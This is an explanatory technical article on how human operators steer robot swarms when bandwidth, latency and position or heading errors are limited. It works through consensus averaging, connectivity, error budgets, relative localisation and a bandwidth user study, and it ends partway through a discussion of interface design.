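# Human influence over robot swarms under limited bandwidth and localisation

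## What makes a swarm hard to see and hard to command

A robot swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate through local rules and interactions with their neighbours, with no central controller. Its operator is the person who directs or supervises it, usually from a distance. Engineers have proposed swarms for search, environmental monitoring, reconnaissance and space exploration because a swarm can keep working after some robots fail and can grow without a redesign. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) surveys the research on how people control swarms. According to the survey, an operator can notice where the automatic behaviour falls short, act on information that the robots lack, and change the goal partway through a mission.

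No robot in a swarm holds a plan for the whole. The swarm's overall behaviour comes from interactions between neighbouring robots, and a single robot would probably achieve little alone. Ordinary robot teams, by contrast, have explicit goals and plans, and their members can often work alone.

### A flock of robots

Flocking is the standard example. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) wanted to animate birds on a computer without scripting each bird's path. He gave every simulated bird the same three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. These rules produce a moving flock without specifying its direction or shape. But Reynolds admitted to spending a lot of time trying to get "uncooperative flocks to move as intended".

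Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, simulated a flock of forty wheeled robots that a person had to guide over hidden targets in a field 100 metres square. Each robot could sense neighbours within 4 metres, and every two seconds it averaged its heading (its direction of travel) with theirs. When the operator switched on the spacing rules, each robot also backed away from neighbours closer than 1.5 metres and moved towards those more than 3 metres away, counting only the nearest five. The only other commands were to stop and to take a heading. To send the flock north, the operator could broadcast "north" to all forty robots and then wait for the averaging to settle.

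### One command around the loop

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. Localisation error is the difference between a robot's actual position or heading and its own estimate of it. All three affect the order to go north, but at different points.

The order first crosses the link from operator to swarm. A narrow link can usually carry it, because the message is short and every robot gets the same one, so its length does not grow with the swarm. Latency does more harm than limited bandwidth at this stage. In one condition, Walker and colleagues delayed messages by 10 seconds in each direction. With that delay, robots moving at 0.5 metres a second travel 5 metres on their old heading before the order reaches them.

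Each robot then has to convert "north" into a turn, using its own estimate of which way it faces. If that estimate is off by 30 degrees, the robot drives 30 degrees away from north. In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues named this problem intent mismatch, the gap between what the operator meant by a command and how a robot interprets it. Their operators clicked a point on a map instead of choosing a heading, so errors in a robot's estimate of its position mattered too. A faster link doesn't fix intent mismatch, because the robot can receive a command intact and still carry it out wrongly.

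Once the robots are moving, they correct one another by averaging headings. This depends on the links between robots, which are separate from the operator's link and have their own bandwidth and latency. With a strong operator link and weak links between robots, all forty receive the order and then scatter, each on its own version of north. With the strengths reversed, the swarm may settle neatly on a heading while the operator gets almost no word of it. (The robots in the latency experiment did without radio for this step. They estimated a neighbour's heading by watching its position change, which works badly while everyone is also shuffling to fix the spacing. That is why Walker and colleagues left the spacing rules off until the operator asked for them.)

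Bandwidth matters most for reports from the robots to the operator. Each robot has its own position and heading to report, so the incoming traffic grows with the swarm while the outgoing order stays the same size. On a low-bandwidth link, some robots go unreported, or their reports arrive at different times and the operator sees robots as they were at different moments. Kolling and colleagues rank this asynchrony with latency and bandwidth among the operator's main practical problems. The robots can also work out a summary among themselves and send only that, as Nunnally and colleagues tried in their bandwidth experiment. Sending and receiving can also fail separately, so a robot with a weak transmitter may receive every order while none of its replies get through.

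The display is already out of date when it updates. With the 10-second delays, the operator saw the swarm as it had been 10 seconds before, and saw the response to a new order 20 seconds after the click. Between the moment shown on the display and the arrival of the next order, each robot had travelled 10 metres, more than twice the distance at which it could sense a neighbour. Localisation error also makes the display inaccurate, because each robot reports its own estimates. If the robot that is 30 degrees out has no second compass to check against, it drives 30 degrees off north but reports its heading as north, so the display shows it following the order.

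### Consensus, fragmentation and connectivity

In consensus, each robot repeatedly averages a value, such as heading, with its neighbours until they agree. For example, if three robots are ordered north, their various errors might leave A heading 30 degrees west of north, B due north and C 60 degrees east of north. If each can communicate with both others, one round of averaging puts all three on a heading of 10 degrees east of north.

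If A and C communicate only with B, the robots form a chain. After one round A is at 15 degrees west, B at 10 east and C at 30 east. After three rounds they are at about 3, 9 and 14 degrees east, and they end up near 8.6 degrees instead of 10 because B's heading enters all three averages while the others' headings enter only two. Walker and colleagues note both effects for their own swarm: a fully linked group agrees in one cycle, and an incompletely linked one usually settles with some bias. The flock misses north in both cases because averaging brings the headings into agreement but removes errors only to the extent that they cancel.

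If the link between B and C breaks at the start, A and B settle on 15 degrees west while C carries on at 60 degrees east. Two robots leaving the same spot on those headings at 0.5 metres a second are about 6 metres apart after ten seconds, which is out of sensing range in the simulated flock. The splitting of a swarm into groups that can no longer communicate is called fragmentation. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) points out that a disconnected network cannot reach agreement unless all its members agreed to begin with, so more averaging cannot fix the split.

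An operator would like some warning before that happens, and connectivity measures how well the communication network holds together. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix, which has one row and one column per robot. Each diagonal entry is the number of neighbours that robot has. Every other entry is −1 if the two robots share a link and 0 if they don't.

| Network of A, B and C | Rows of the Laplacian | Eigenvalues | Connectivity |
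|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1), (−1, −1, 2) | 0, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Chain | (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1), (0, −1, 1) | 0, 1, 3 | 1 |
| Chain with the B–C link broken | (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular pattern of numbers without otherwise changing it. In the pattern (1, 0, −1), A and C disagree and B sits halfway between them. The chain's matrix multiplies this pattern by 1, giving (1, 0, −1), and the triangle's matrix multiplies it by 3, giving (3, 0, −3). Olfati-Saber and colleagues use a continuous form of consensus, in which each robot's value changes at a rate equal to the sum of its differences from its neighbours. A disagreement with eigenvalue λ then shrinks over time as e^(−λt), so this one shrinks three times as fast in the triangle as in the chain. In the broken chain, the pattern (1,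 1, −2), with A and B together against C, has eigenvalue 0 and never shrinks. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 because it belongs to the pattern in which all the robots already agree, so the second smallest is the one that measures how fast they reach agreement.

Fiedler (1973) proved in *Algebraic connectivity of graphs* that the value is zero exactly when the network is disconnected. It is n for n fully linked robots and 2(1 − cos(π/n)) for a chain of n. Ten robots in a chain therefore have a value of about 0.098, compared with 10 if they are fully linked, so a swarm strung out along a corridor is very slow to agree even though it is connected. Fiedler also showed that, unless every robot is linked to every other, the value never exceeds the smallest number of robots whose loss would split the network. Because one disconnected robot reduces the whole swarm's value to zero, Nunnally and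 colleagues calculated it on the largest connected group, as long as that group held more than half the robots.

### How effort grows with the number of robots

Kolling and colleagues describe the operator's effort with the notation computer scientists use for how the work in a procedure grows with the size of its input. Effort is O(n), read "order n", when it rises in proportion to the number of robots, n. This is the case when robots search separate areas after a disaster, since each needs the same attention in turn. Effort is O(1) when it stays constant. Ordering robots north takes one click whether there are forty or four hundred, provided that they avoid collisions and work out their own headings. Effort grows faster than n when robots depend on one another but cannot coordinate themselves, as when a person drives several of them to push one box.

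A working swarm only sometimes achieves O(1) command effort, meaning effort that stays constant as robots are added. An operator who divides the swarm into k groups has k groups to command, and more work if they get in each other's way. The same burden can arise when a swarm fragments unintentionally. Watching the swarm also takes effort, even when commanding it does not. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, cite evidence that larger swarms tend to raise perceived difficulty and mental demand because the operator sees more movement. A display can hide the individual robots, but operators often want to see them when looking for a fault.

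For robots that each need attention, the usual starting point is neglect tolerance, which is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls too far. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, call that period the neglect time. They use "neglect tolerance" for the pair of neglect time and interaction time, the time the operator needs to bring a robot back to its best. They estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, as one plus the neglect time divided by the interaction time. If a robot can run unattended for 60 seconds and takes 20 seconds to instruct, the operator has time to instruct three others before returning to it, so fan-out is 4.

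In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood estimate how many robots one operator can control by dividing a robot's activity time, the period in which it does useful work after a command, by the interaction time. If a robot works during its 20 seconds of instruction and for 60 seconds afterwards, its activity time is 80 seconds and the answer is 4. If it stands still during instruction, the answer is 3, because one of the four is always idle. Latency lowers both figures. If the operator waits out a 20-second round trip before leaving each robot, the interaction time doubles to 40 seconds and the first figure falls to 2.5.

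Crandall and colleagues derived their fan-out formula for robots that perform independently of one another. Robots in a flock affect each other's performance, so fan-out is a poor guide to how many of them one person can direct. It becomes useful again when the operator manages several separate groups.

### Where the limits bind

Water is probably the hardest setting. Radio carries less than 2 metres there, so underwater robots mostly communicate by sound. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026), acoustic links have ranges of 100 metres to 20 kilometres and carry between 10 bits and 100 kilobits a second. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes 10 seconds to travel 15 kilometres, the same delay Walker and colleagues simulated. If one robot's position and heading fit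 into 100 bits, reports from forty robots take 0.04 seconds to transmit on the fastest of these links and nearly seven minutes on the slowest.

Satellite positioning does not work underwater either. Most vehicles rely on dead reckoning, which estimates position by adding up measured speed and heading from a known starting point. According to *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025), this estimate drifts over time unless the vehicle has an outside reference. Recognisable terrain can serve as one, but much of the seabed has few features.

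Indoors, walls weaken radio and block satellite signals. *MoRoCo* (2025), which presents a scheme for coordinating several operators and a robot fleet under restricted communication, measured signal strength at different robot positions in an office. Where link quality depends on position, an order that sends the swarm around a corner may leave the operator unable to call it back. Radio interference, including the deliberate jamming that drone crews in Ukraine face, causes similar losses in the open. Resending lost messages takes time and bandwidth.

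In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2012) wrote that earlier user studies had all assumed perfect information between the operator and the swarm. They noted that radio limits could make this assumption unrealistic, for example in indoor search and rescue or underwater exploration. Their own study restricted bandwidth. In the same year, Walker and colleagues published what they described as the first study of latency in human–swarm interaction. According to *MoRoCo*, joystick and wristband interfaces for supervising several robots still typically depend on a consistent and reliable link.

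## Estimating how far a command will be distorted by position and heading errors

An operator who clicks a point on the map can estimate how far off course the swarm is likely to go. The calculation starts with one robot, then accounts for averaging between neighbours, and finally for conditions that make averaging less effective than expected.

### One robot

Suppose a robot is told to head towards a point 5 metres due north, but its estimate of its own position is 1 metre too far east. It calculates that the point lies slightly west of north and heads that way. The error in its direction, in radians, is roughly the sideways position error divided by the distance to the point. Here that is 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees. If the point were 50 metres away, the same position error would change the direction by only about 1.1 degrees. An error along the line to the point barely affects the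 direction, but it makes the robot stop early or late.

A position error makes a robot miss its target by the same distance however far it travels. If a robot believes it is 1 metre east of its true position and drives the distance it has calculated, it stops 1 metre west of the target, because its whole map is shifted by a metre. The resulting error in its direction of travel is smaller for more distant targets. With a heading error, the angle stays the same and the miss grows with distance. A robot whose compass is off by 11.5 degrees misses by 1 metre after travelling 5 metres, and by about 10 metres after travelling 50.

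If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the command-error model that Nunnally and colleagues used, position errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre and heading errors one of 60 degrees. For a point 5 metres away, the position error is equivalent to about 11.5 degrees, so the combined error is √(11.5² + 60²), or about 61 degrees, barely more than the heading error alone. Heading error matters more on most moves, because the two contribute equally only when the distance to the point equals the position error divided by the heading error in radians. That distance is about 1 metre in this model, and would be about 11 metres if the heading error were only 5 degrees.

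With a standard deviation of 60 degrees, about two-thirds of the robots set off within 60 degrees of the right direction. About 13% set off more than 90 degrees from it, so they move partly away from the target.

### How averaging reduces independent errors

Consensus reduces heading error because one robot's error to the left tends to cancel another's to the right. If N fully linked robots average their headings, and each has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the sum of their errors has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The standard deviation of the agreed heading is therefore σ/√N.

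| Connected robots | Typical error of the agreed heading | Sideways miss after 50 m of travel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 43 m |
| 4 | 30° | 25 m |
| 30 | 11° | 9.5 m |
| 120 | 5.5° | 4.8 m |

The miss distance is 50 metres multiplied by the sine of the angular error. Quadrupling the number of robots halves the angular error, so each further improvement requires more robots than the last. These errors are typical values, and some commands will exceed them. With 30 robots, about one command in three will miss by more than 9.5 metres, and about one in twenty by more than 19 metres.

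The rule treats angles as ordinary numbers, which is safe only when they are small. Headings of 350 and 10 degrees would average to 180, although both robots are pointing nearly north. A better method is to treat each heading as an arrow of length 1, add the arrows and take the direction of the result. With 60-degree errors, the forward part of an arrow averages e^(−σ²/2), or 0.58, with σ in radians, because misaligned robots contribute less forward motion. The sideways part averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.67. For 30 robots, the sideways part of the average arrow has a standard deviation of 0.67/√30, or 0.12. Dividing this by 0.58 gives a typical error in the group's direction of 0.21 radians, or about 12 degrees, compared with 11 from the rule.

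For a reasonably large group, this calculation simplifies to √(sinh(σ²)/N). The result differs from the simple rule by less than 1% for heading errors of 30 degrees or less, but the difference grows quickly above that. Walker and colleagues gave their forty robots a Gaussian heading error of N(0, 4π/9). If 4π/9 is the standard deviation, it equals 80 degrees, and the correction raises the typical error of the agreed heading from 13 degrees to 17. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 68 degrees, and the correction raises the typical error from 11 degrees to 12.5.

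Plain averaging is also the best way to combine readings from equally poor compasses. Xiao, Boyd and Lall (2005), in *A Scheme for Robust Distributed Sensor Fusion Based on Average Consensus*, describe how a network can use consensus to compute the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the measurements most probable, when sensor errors are independent and Gaussian. If some compasses are better than others, that estimate weights each reading by one over its variance. If one robot in a swarm of 30 has a 2-degree error and the rest have 60-degree errors, a plain average is still about 11 degrees out, while the weighted average is about 2 degrees out. To apply the weights, the robots need to know which compass is the good one.

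### Uneven weights and broken links

The σ/√N rule assumes that every robot counts equally. On a fixed network with two-way links, neighbour averaging instead weights each robot by its number of neighbours plus one. Multiplying a robot's new heading by that number gives the sum of the old headings of the robot and its neighbours. Adding these sums across the swarm counts each old heading once for its own robot and once for every neighbour, so the weighted total stays the same from round to round. The final heading is therefore the average with those weights.

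Duan (2024), in *Discrete-time Averaging Systems*, works through a network of four robots. Robot 2 is linked to all the others, and the only other link is between robots 3 and 4. Each robot's weight is proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. These totals are 2, 4, 3 and 3, so the weights are 1/6, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/4. With unequal weights, the typical error is σ multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For 60-degree errors this is 30.8 degrees, barely worse than the 30 degrees from equal weights.

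The loss is much larger when one robot has far more weight than the others. If a relay vehicle with a strong radio links 29 small robots that cannot reach one another, its heading gets 34% of the weight. The typical error is then about 22 degrees, the same as for seven or eight equally weighted robots. A chain of 30 robots has almost even weights and an error of 11 degrees, but it takes about 260 rounds, or nearly nine minutes at one round every two seconds, to reduce the slowest-shrinking disagreement by 63%.

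Robots can remove the uneven weighting by using the link weights that Xiao, Boyd and Lall describe in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*. Each link gets a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the larger of the neighbour counts at its two ends, and each robot gives the remaining weight to its own value. The swarm then converges on the true average even as links come and go, provided the links that keep recurring would together connect every robot. Each step takes two rounds of messages, because robots exchange their neighbour counts as well as their headings. Convergence can also be slow. In the relay example, disagreement among the small robots takes about 30 steps to fall by 63%, compared with one or two under plain averaging. The paper adds that communication delays make the true average very hard to preserve.

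One-way links can prevent averaging altogether. In another of Duan's examples, robot 2 receives robot 1's value but robot 1 receives nothing, so both end up with robot 1's original value. In a larger swarm, if one robot receives nothing and its heading reaches all the others, directly or through neighbours, the whole swarm settles on that robot's heading. Thirty robots then have a typical error of 60 degrees, instead of the 11 degrees they would have with averaging. If two robots or groups receive nothing from outside, each keeps its own heading, and robots that receive from both settle somewhere in between.

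Robots may also disconnect before they agree. The headings of two robots with independent 60-degree errors typically differ by about 85 degrees. If the robots start side by side, travel at 0.5 metres a second and don't correct their headings, they are out of the simulated 4-metre range in about six seconds. At one round of averaging every two seconds, that allows only about three rounds. If a swarm of 30 splits into groups of 20 and 10, the groups' typical heading errors are about 13 and 19 degrees, and their headings typically differ by about 23 degrees. After 50 metres of travel, the groups are about 20 metres apart.

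All of this assumes that each robot's error stays fixed while the averaging runs. Xiao, Boyd and Kim, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Least-Mean-Square Deviation*, study the case where every update adds fresh random noise. Disagreement then settles at a steady level above zero, so an operator cannot get perfect agreement by waiting longer.

### Errors that every robot shares

Averaging does not reduce an error that all the robots share. If every compass reads 10 degrees too far east, so does their average. With a shared bias b and independent errors of size σ, the average over N robots has a typical error of √(b² + σ²/N). For a 10-degree bias and 60-degree independent errors, that is 14.8 degrees with 30 robots and 10.6 with 300. Adding more robots never brings it below 10 degrees, which would cause a sideways miss of 8.7 metres after 50 metres of travel.

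Even a weak correlation between the robots' errors limits how much averaging can reduce them. Suppose the correlation is 0.1, perhaps because the robots use the same model of compass near the same steel structure. The error of the average is then σ√(0.1 + 0.9/N), which is about 22 degrees for 30 robots and cannot fall below 19 degrees however many robots are added.

*Patterns, transitions and the role of leaders in the collective dynamics* (2012) studied small robotic boats that all tended to drift slightly counter-clockwise. The researchers could not eliminate this shared bias and called it the most significant source of error in their experiments. In the middle range of noise, leader boats made the flock more coherent when they moved in the direction of the bias, but reduced its coherence or changed its direction when they moved against it.

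Robots that share a position or heading bias can agree perfectly and wrongly report that they are on course, so their agreement cannot reveal the error. Finding the bias requires an outside reference, such as a landmark of known position or a satellite fix taken before the robots go indoors.

### Localising without satellites

Robots can reduce their errors by measuring their positions relative to one another. Many recent systems use ultra-wideband radio, which measures the distance between two robots from the travel time of short pulses and also identifies the sender. Distance does not give direction, so designers usually add another sensor.

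Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Relative Localization Based on Ultra-WideBand and LiDAR for Multi-robot*, combined ultra-wideband radio, which measures the distances between robots, with a laser scanner, which locates nearby objects but cannot distinguish identical robots. Each robot identifies its teammates by matching the pattern of radio distances to the pattern of scanned objects. In a test with eight robots in a 6-by-17-metre room, each distance took 2 bytes to send. When every robot shared five of its seven distances, or 10 bytes per robot, one robot located its teammates with average errors of 0.16 to 0.53 metres. With no sharing, the errors reached 6.4 metres and one teammate, hidden behind an obstacle, could not be located at all. Sharing a single distance gave a worse result for that teammate, because the method placed it 20.6 metres from its true position, more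 than the length of the room.

That method finds positions but not headings. The same group added wheel odometry, a running estimate of movement from wheel rotation, in *Distributed Relative Localization for Homogeneous Multi-Robot Systems through UWB Ranging* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each robot broadcasts its estimated position and heading in an 8-byte message 20 times a second, and its teammates match the reported path to moving objects in their laser scans. With three real robots, the average errors were 0.126 metres and 2.3 degrees, and total traffic was 0.48 kilobytes a second. Ten simulated robots had similar errors and used 1.6 kilobytes a second. A teammate has to travel 2.5 metres before tracking begins, which takes at least 12 seconds at the test robots' top speed of 0.2 metres a second.

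Measuring bearings directly avoids that wait. In *CREPES-X*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted each robot with infrared lights that flash an identity code, a fisheye camera to see other robots' codes, a ranging radio and motion sensors. The system's errors in real-world tests were 7 centimetres and 2.2 degrees. It can estimate positions and headings from a single moment's measurements, so those estimates do not drift. It also works for two robots that can't see each other if a chain of robots, each in view of the next, connects them. The robots share their measurements over Wi-Fi, which probably creates much more traffic than sharing odometry alone. If each robot sent 100 motion readings a second as six 4-byte numbers, those readings alone would take 2.4 kilobytes a second per robot.

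Robots can also navigate by their surroundings. With visual odometry, a robot tracks its own movement with a camera and can send teammates only its estimated position, which uses little bandwidth. Cao and colleagues point out that such methods require the robots' starting positions relative to one another, and that the estimates drift. In collaborative SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), robots exchange descriptions of the places they see, look for matches and estimate all their paths together. A match can correct accumulated drift, but the descriptions are large and the method needs recognisable scenery.

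In a field test reported in *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026), bandwidth was sufficient at first, but demand outgrew it as the robots recognised more places in common. Tests of *riMESA* (2026), a newer method for the shared estimation step, had robots start exchanges five times a second and assumed there was always enough bandwidth. The tests did include failed connections, which matter because, in the three-robot Wi-Fi records behind *COSMO-Bench* (2025), distance affected whether robots could connect but not how much data they could send once connected.

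The 2-degree heading figures are errors in the robots' headings relative to one another, not to north. A swarm with this information can set off in formation instead of scattering, but the whole formation can still go the wrong way. Accuracy improves most when at least one robot has a good outside reference. If that robot measures north to within 2 degrees and a teammate measures their relative heading to within 2.3 degrees, the teammate's error relative to north is about 3 degrees. Matching that by averaging compasses with 60-degree errors would take around 400 robots.

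### Choosing what to improve

Better localisation and more connected robots reduce the angle of error. More frequent correction does not change the angle but shortens the distance over which the error builds up. Research on animals suggests that correction may matter more than averaging in some groups. *Restrictions on the dynamic growth of navigation accuracy in groups of animals* (Binhi, 2017) describes the "many wrongs principle", by which groups navigate better because individual errors average out. In Binhi's model, at some noise levels, grouping is an advantage only up to a certain size. *Entropy-production cost limits hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026) instead fits a model in which birds wander off course and turn back once their error passes a threshold. It attributes the better homing of larger flocks entirely to a lower threshold. This is one model of one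 species, so it is only weak evidence about robots.

For a robot swarm, the choice can follow from a few measurements:

1. Convert the acceptable miss into an angle. A miss of 5 metres after 50 metres of travel allows an error of 5.7 degrees.
2. Send test commands in several directions and record the robots' initial headings with an outside reference, before they start averaging. The mean error across robots and commands estimates the shared bias, and the spread around it estimates the independent error. With 60-degree errors, ten commands to 30 robots fix the bias to within about 3.5 degrees, provided that each command produces fresh errors.
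3. If the bias is larger than the allowed angle, work on localisation, because extra robots won't help. Recalibrate the compasses or give some robots an outside reference. If the bias is steady, the operator can simply aim off by the same amount in the other direction.
4. If the bias is acceptable, divide the square of the independent error by the square of the allowed angle minus the square of the bias. This gives the number of connected robots needed. With no bias and an allowed angle of 5.7 degrees, 60-degree errors call for about 110 robots (over 130 with the circular correction), and 20-degree errors call for 13. If the swarm has enough robots but keeps splitting, improve the links. If it is far short, improve localisation, since halving each robot's error does as much as quadrupling the number of robots.
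5. If neither is practical, correct more often, provided that the operator can see where the swarm really is. When each new command aims at the target again, the final miss depends mainly on the last leg. With an 11-degree error, a last leg of 10 metres gives a miss of about 1.9 metres instead of 9.5. Correction works against a shared bias too. But each new command brings fresh heading errors, as Walker and colleagues note, so a leg has to be long enough for the robots to settle. It also has to allow for the distance they cover before the operator sees any response.

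## Deciding what the swarm should report back

An operator must know where the swarm is to correct its course usefully, but thirty robots cannot all report at once over a slow link. A designer can let a few robots report at a time. Alternatively, the robots can calculate an aggregate state, such as the swarm's mean position, spread and mean heading, and send only that.

### The three-bandwidth experiment

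Nunnally and colleagues compared both options with full reporting in their 2012 bandwidth study. They paid 25 people from the University of Pittsburgh to steer 30 simulated robots around an open area in search of six coloured targets. Participants could click a point for the swarm to head towards or press a button to stop it. The area had six regions, each with one target, and participants had the regions on paper. When a robot came close to a target, the robot's icon turned the target's colour. At the end of the trial, participants matched the colours to the regions.

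The robots moved at 0.5 metres a second and averaged headings with neighbours within 4 metres. They had the same 1-metre position errors and 60-degree heading errors as in the earlier calculations. The position error made it hard to tell which side of a border a target was on, so participants had to bring several robots to it or rule out the other regions. After ten minutes of practice, each participant did one ten-minute trial at each of the three bandwidth levels, in random order.

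With low bandwidth, only one robot could report at a time, and it then passed its turn to a random neighbour. The screen kept the last 21 reports. Even if every robot could reach every other, 21 reports would cover only about 16 of the 30 robots, because some would report more than once. Robots with many neighbours got more turns, so the screen over-represented the densest part of the swarm. Since turns passed only between neighbours, a group that had split away from the reporting robot could not report.

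With medium bandwidth, the robots pooled their positions and headings over their own network. The screen showed an ellipse around the mean position, sized by the spread of the robots, and gave the standard deviation of their headings, so participants could see how well the robots agreed. Up to four robots could report every half second, so smaller groups that had broken away could send their own information. Coloured percentages showed how much of each group could sense each target.

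With high bandwidth, every robot reported its position and heading every half second. Participants had no summary and judged whether the robots agreed by watching them move.

The swarm's mean connectivity was lower in the low-bandwidth condition than in the medium (p < 0.01) and high (p < 0.05) conditions, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if bandwidth had no effect. Participants also sent fewer commands in the low condition (p < 0.03), probably because they had to wait for enough reports before deciding anything. The medium and high conditions did not differ significantly on either measure.

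These results concern connectivity and commands, not how many targets people matched. Nunnally and colleagues state in *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* that people searched poorly in the low condition and well in the other two. The group also published *Connectivity differences between human operators of swarms and bandwidth limitations* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012). All three papers appear to describe the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

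### Small and frequent commands

Nunnally and colleagues warned participants that every new command could break links between robots, and encouraged them to send few. Yet connectivity was higher in trials with more commands (p < 0.001). Participants who sent many commands also tended to click close to the middle of the swarm (p < 0.001). The researchers called this the "small and frequent" strategy, and some participants discovered it during the session.

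Geometry may explain why clicking in the middle of the swarm works. If the operator clicks a distant point, all the robots try to turn the same way, and their heading errors drive them apart. If the operator clicks in the middle, robots on the north side turn south and robots on the south side turn north, so the swarm contracts. With 60-degree heading errors, a robot's inward speed averages about 58% of its full speed, or 0.29 metres a second, until the averaging of headings starts to cancel the opposing directions. Another click near the centre turns the robots inward again.

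But participants chose their own strategies, so the correlation does not prove that the strategy caused the better connectivity. More attentive people may have clicked more often and managed the swarm better in other ways. A well-connected swarm may also have been easier to command. An experiment that assigned strategies to participants could separate these explanations. It would also need to count the targets found, since a swarm that keeps regrouping has less time to search.

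### How much the comparison can support

Nunnally and colleagues concluded that information about every individual robot did not improve the interaction, but their data do not establish this. A non-significant difference can mean that two displays work equally well, or that the experiment had too few people to tell them apart. With 25 people who each try both displays, a standard paired test misses a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to choose the largest difference they considered unimportant and then show that the plausible range of the true difference fell within that limit.

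Compared with the high condition, the medium condition removed the individual robots from the screen but added a number for heading agreement. That number may have made up for the lost detail, in which case a screen showing both the robots and the number might work better than either condition. Compared with the low condition, the medium one had fresher data, a summary and a view of groups that had broken away, and any of these could explain its advantage.

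The experiment also assumed that the robots had ample bandwidth between them to compute the summary. Underwater or inside a building, exchanging the data needed for the summary may be as hard as sending the reports it replaces.

### A data budget

Suppose each robot sends three two-byte numbers twice a second, two for its position and one for its heading. Thirty robots then need 30 × 3 × 16 × 2 = 2,880 bits a second before overhead. An aggregate state can fit into eight numbers: two for the mean position, three for the length, width and tilt of the ellipse, and one each for the mean heading, the spread of headings and the number of robots. At the same rate, it needs 8 × 16 × 2 = 256 bits a second, whatever the size of the swarm.

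| What the robots send | Bits per second, 30 robots | Bits per second, 300 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot, two-byte numbers, twice a second | 2,880 | 28,800 |
| Every robot, one-byte numbers, every two seconds | 360 | 3,600 |
| Four group summaries, two-byte numbers, twice a second | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One summary, two-byte numbers, twice a second | 256 | 256 |

Making individual reports shorter and less frequent is worth trying before dropping them. A two-byte coordinate divides a field 100 metres across into steps of 1.5 millimetres, which is needlessly fine if each robot's position estimate is off by a metre. One byte per value gives steps of 39 centimetres for position and 1.4 degrees for heading. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second takes two seconds to travel a metre, so reporting more often than every two seconds adds little. For thirty robots, these changes reduce full reporting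 to 360 bits a second, not far above the rate for the original summary. For three hundred robots, they are not enough on a slow link.

Sending one summary instead of thirty separate reports reduces both overhead and delay. If every message carries ten extra bytes for addressing and error checking, the separate reports take 7,680 bits a second and the summary takes 416. Ignoring overhead, an acoustic link of 100 bits a second takes over 14 seconds to carry one full set of reports, compared with 1.3 seconds for the summary. The first robot to report may have moved 7 metres by the time the last report arrives.

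The robots can compute this summary by consensus, averaging eight values across the swarm. Each robot starts with its own values: its coordinates x and y, then x², y² and xy, the cosine and sine of its heading, and a marker that is 1 on one chosen robot and 0 on all the others. The average of x² minus the square of the average x gives the variance along x, and similar calculations give the rest of the ellipse. The averaged cosine and sine form the average arrow, which gets shorter as the headings disagree. In a swarm of thirty, the marker averages 1/30, so its inverse gives the number of robots.

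In each round of averaging, thirty robots broadcast 16 bytes each, or 3,840 bits in total. Twenty rounds use 76,800 bits, about 53 times as many as one full set of individual reports. Consensus therefore reduces traffic on the operator's link but greatly increases it on the links between robots.

A method that needs fewer bits is to add up the values on the way to a gateway, the robot that holds the link to the operator. Each of the other 29 robots waits for messages from its neighbours farther from the gateway, adds its own values to theirs and sends one message onwards, for a total of 3,712 bits. Whether this takes fewer bits than individual reports depends on how the swarm is arranged. If every robot is next to the gateway, individual reports take only 1,392 bits. If the robots form a chain with the gateway at one end, individual reports take 20,880 bits, because robots near the gateway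 have to pass on everyone else's. However, when values are added up along the way, one broken link removes every robot beyond it from the total.

### What an average can hide

An operator who sees only an ellipse showing the swarm's mean position and spread cannot tell whether the swarm is connected. For example, thirty robots might be split into two tight groups of fifteen, 40 metres apart. Their mean position is halfway between the groups, 20 metres from the nearest robot, and their spread along that line has a standard deviation of 20 metres. If the robots were instead spaced 2.3 metres apart in a 67-metre line with the same centre and direction, the ellipse would be the same. With a communication range of 4 metres, the robots in the line would form a connected network, while the two groups would be cut off from each other.

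Average headings can mislead in the same way. If half the robots drive north and half drive south, the average heading vector has zero length, nearly the same as when all thirty drive in random directions.

Losing contact with a robot can even make a summary of the swarm look better. If one robot strays 60 metres from a tight group of 29, the mean position moves by 2 metres and the spread rises to almost 11 metres. If the stray then stops reporting, the spread drops back to nearly zero, just as it would if the robot had rejoined the group. An operator can tell the two cases apart only by the count, which falls from 30 to 29 when the robot is lost.

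The trials in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) show how much the choice of statistic matters. Thirty-one people used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots to a target while keeping them out of hazards. Each person did six five-minute tasks, for a total of 186. The arena was 120 metres wide, and the researchers checked which robots finished within 12 metres of the target.

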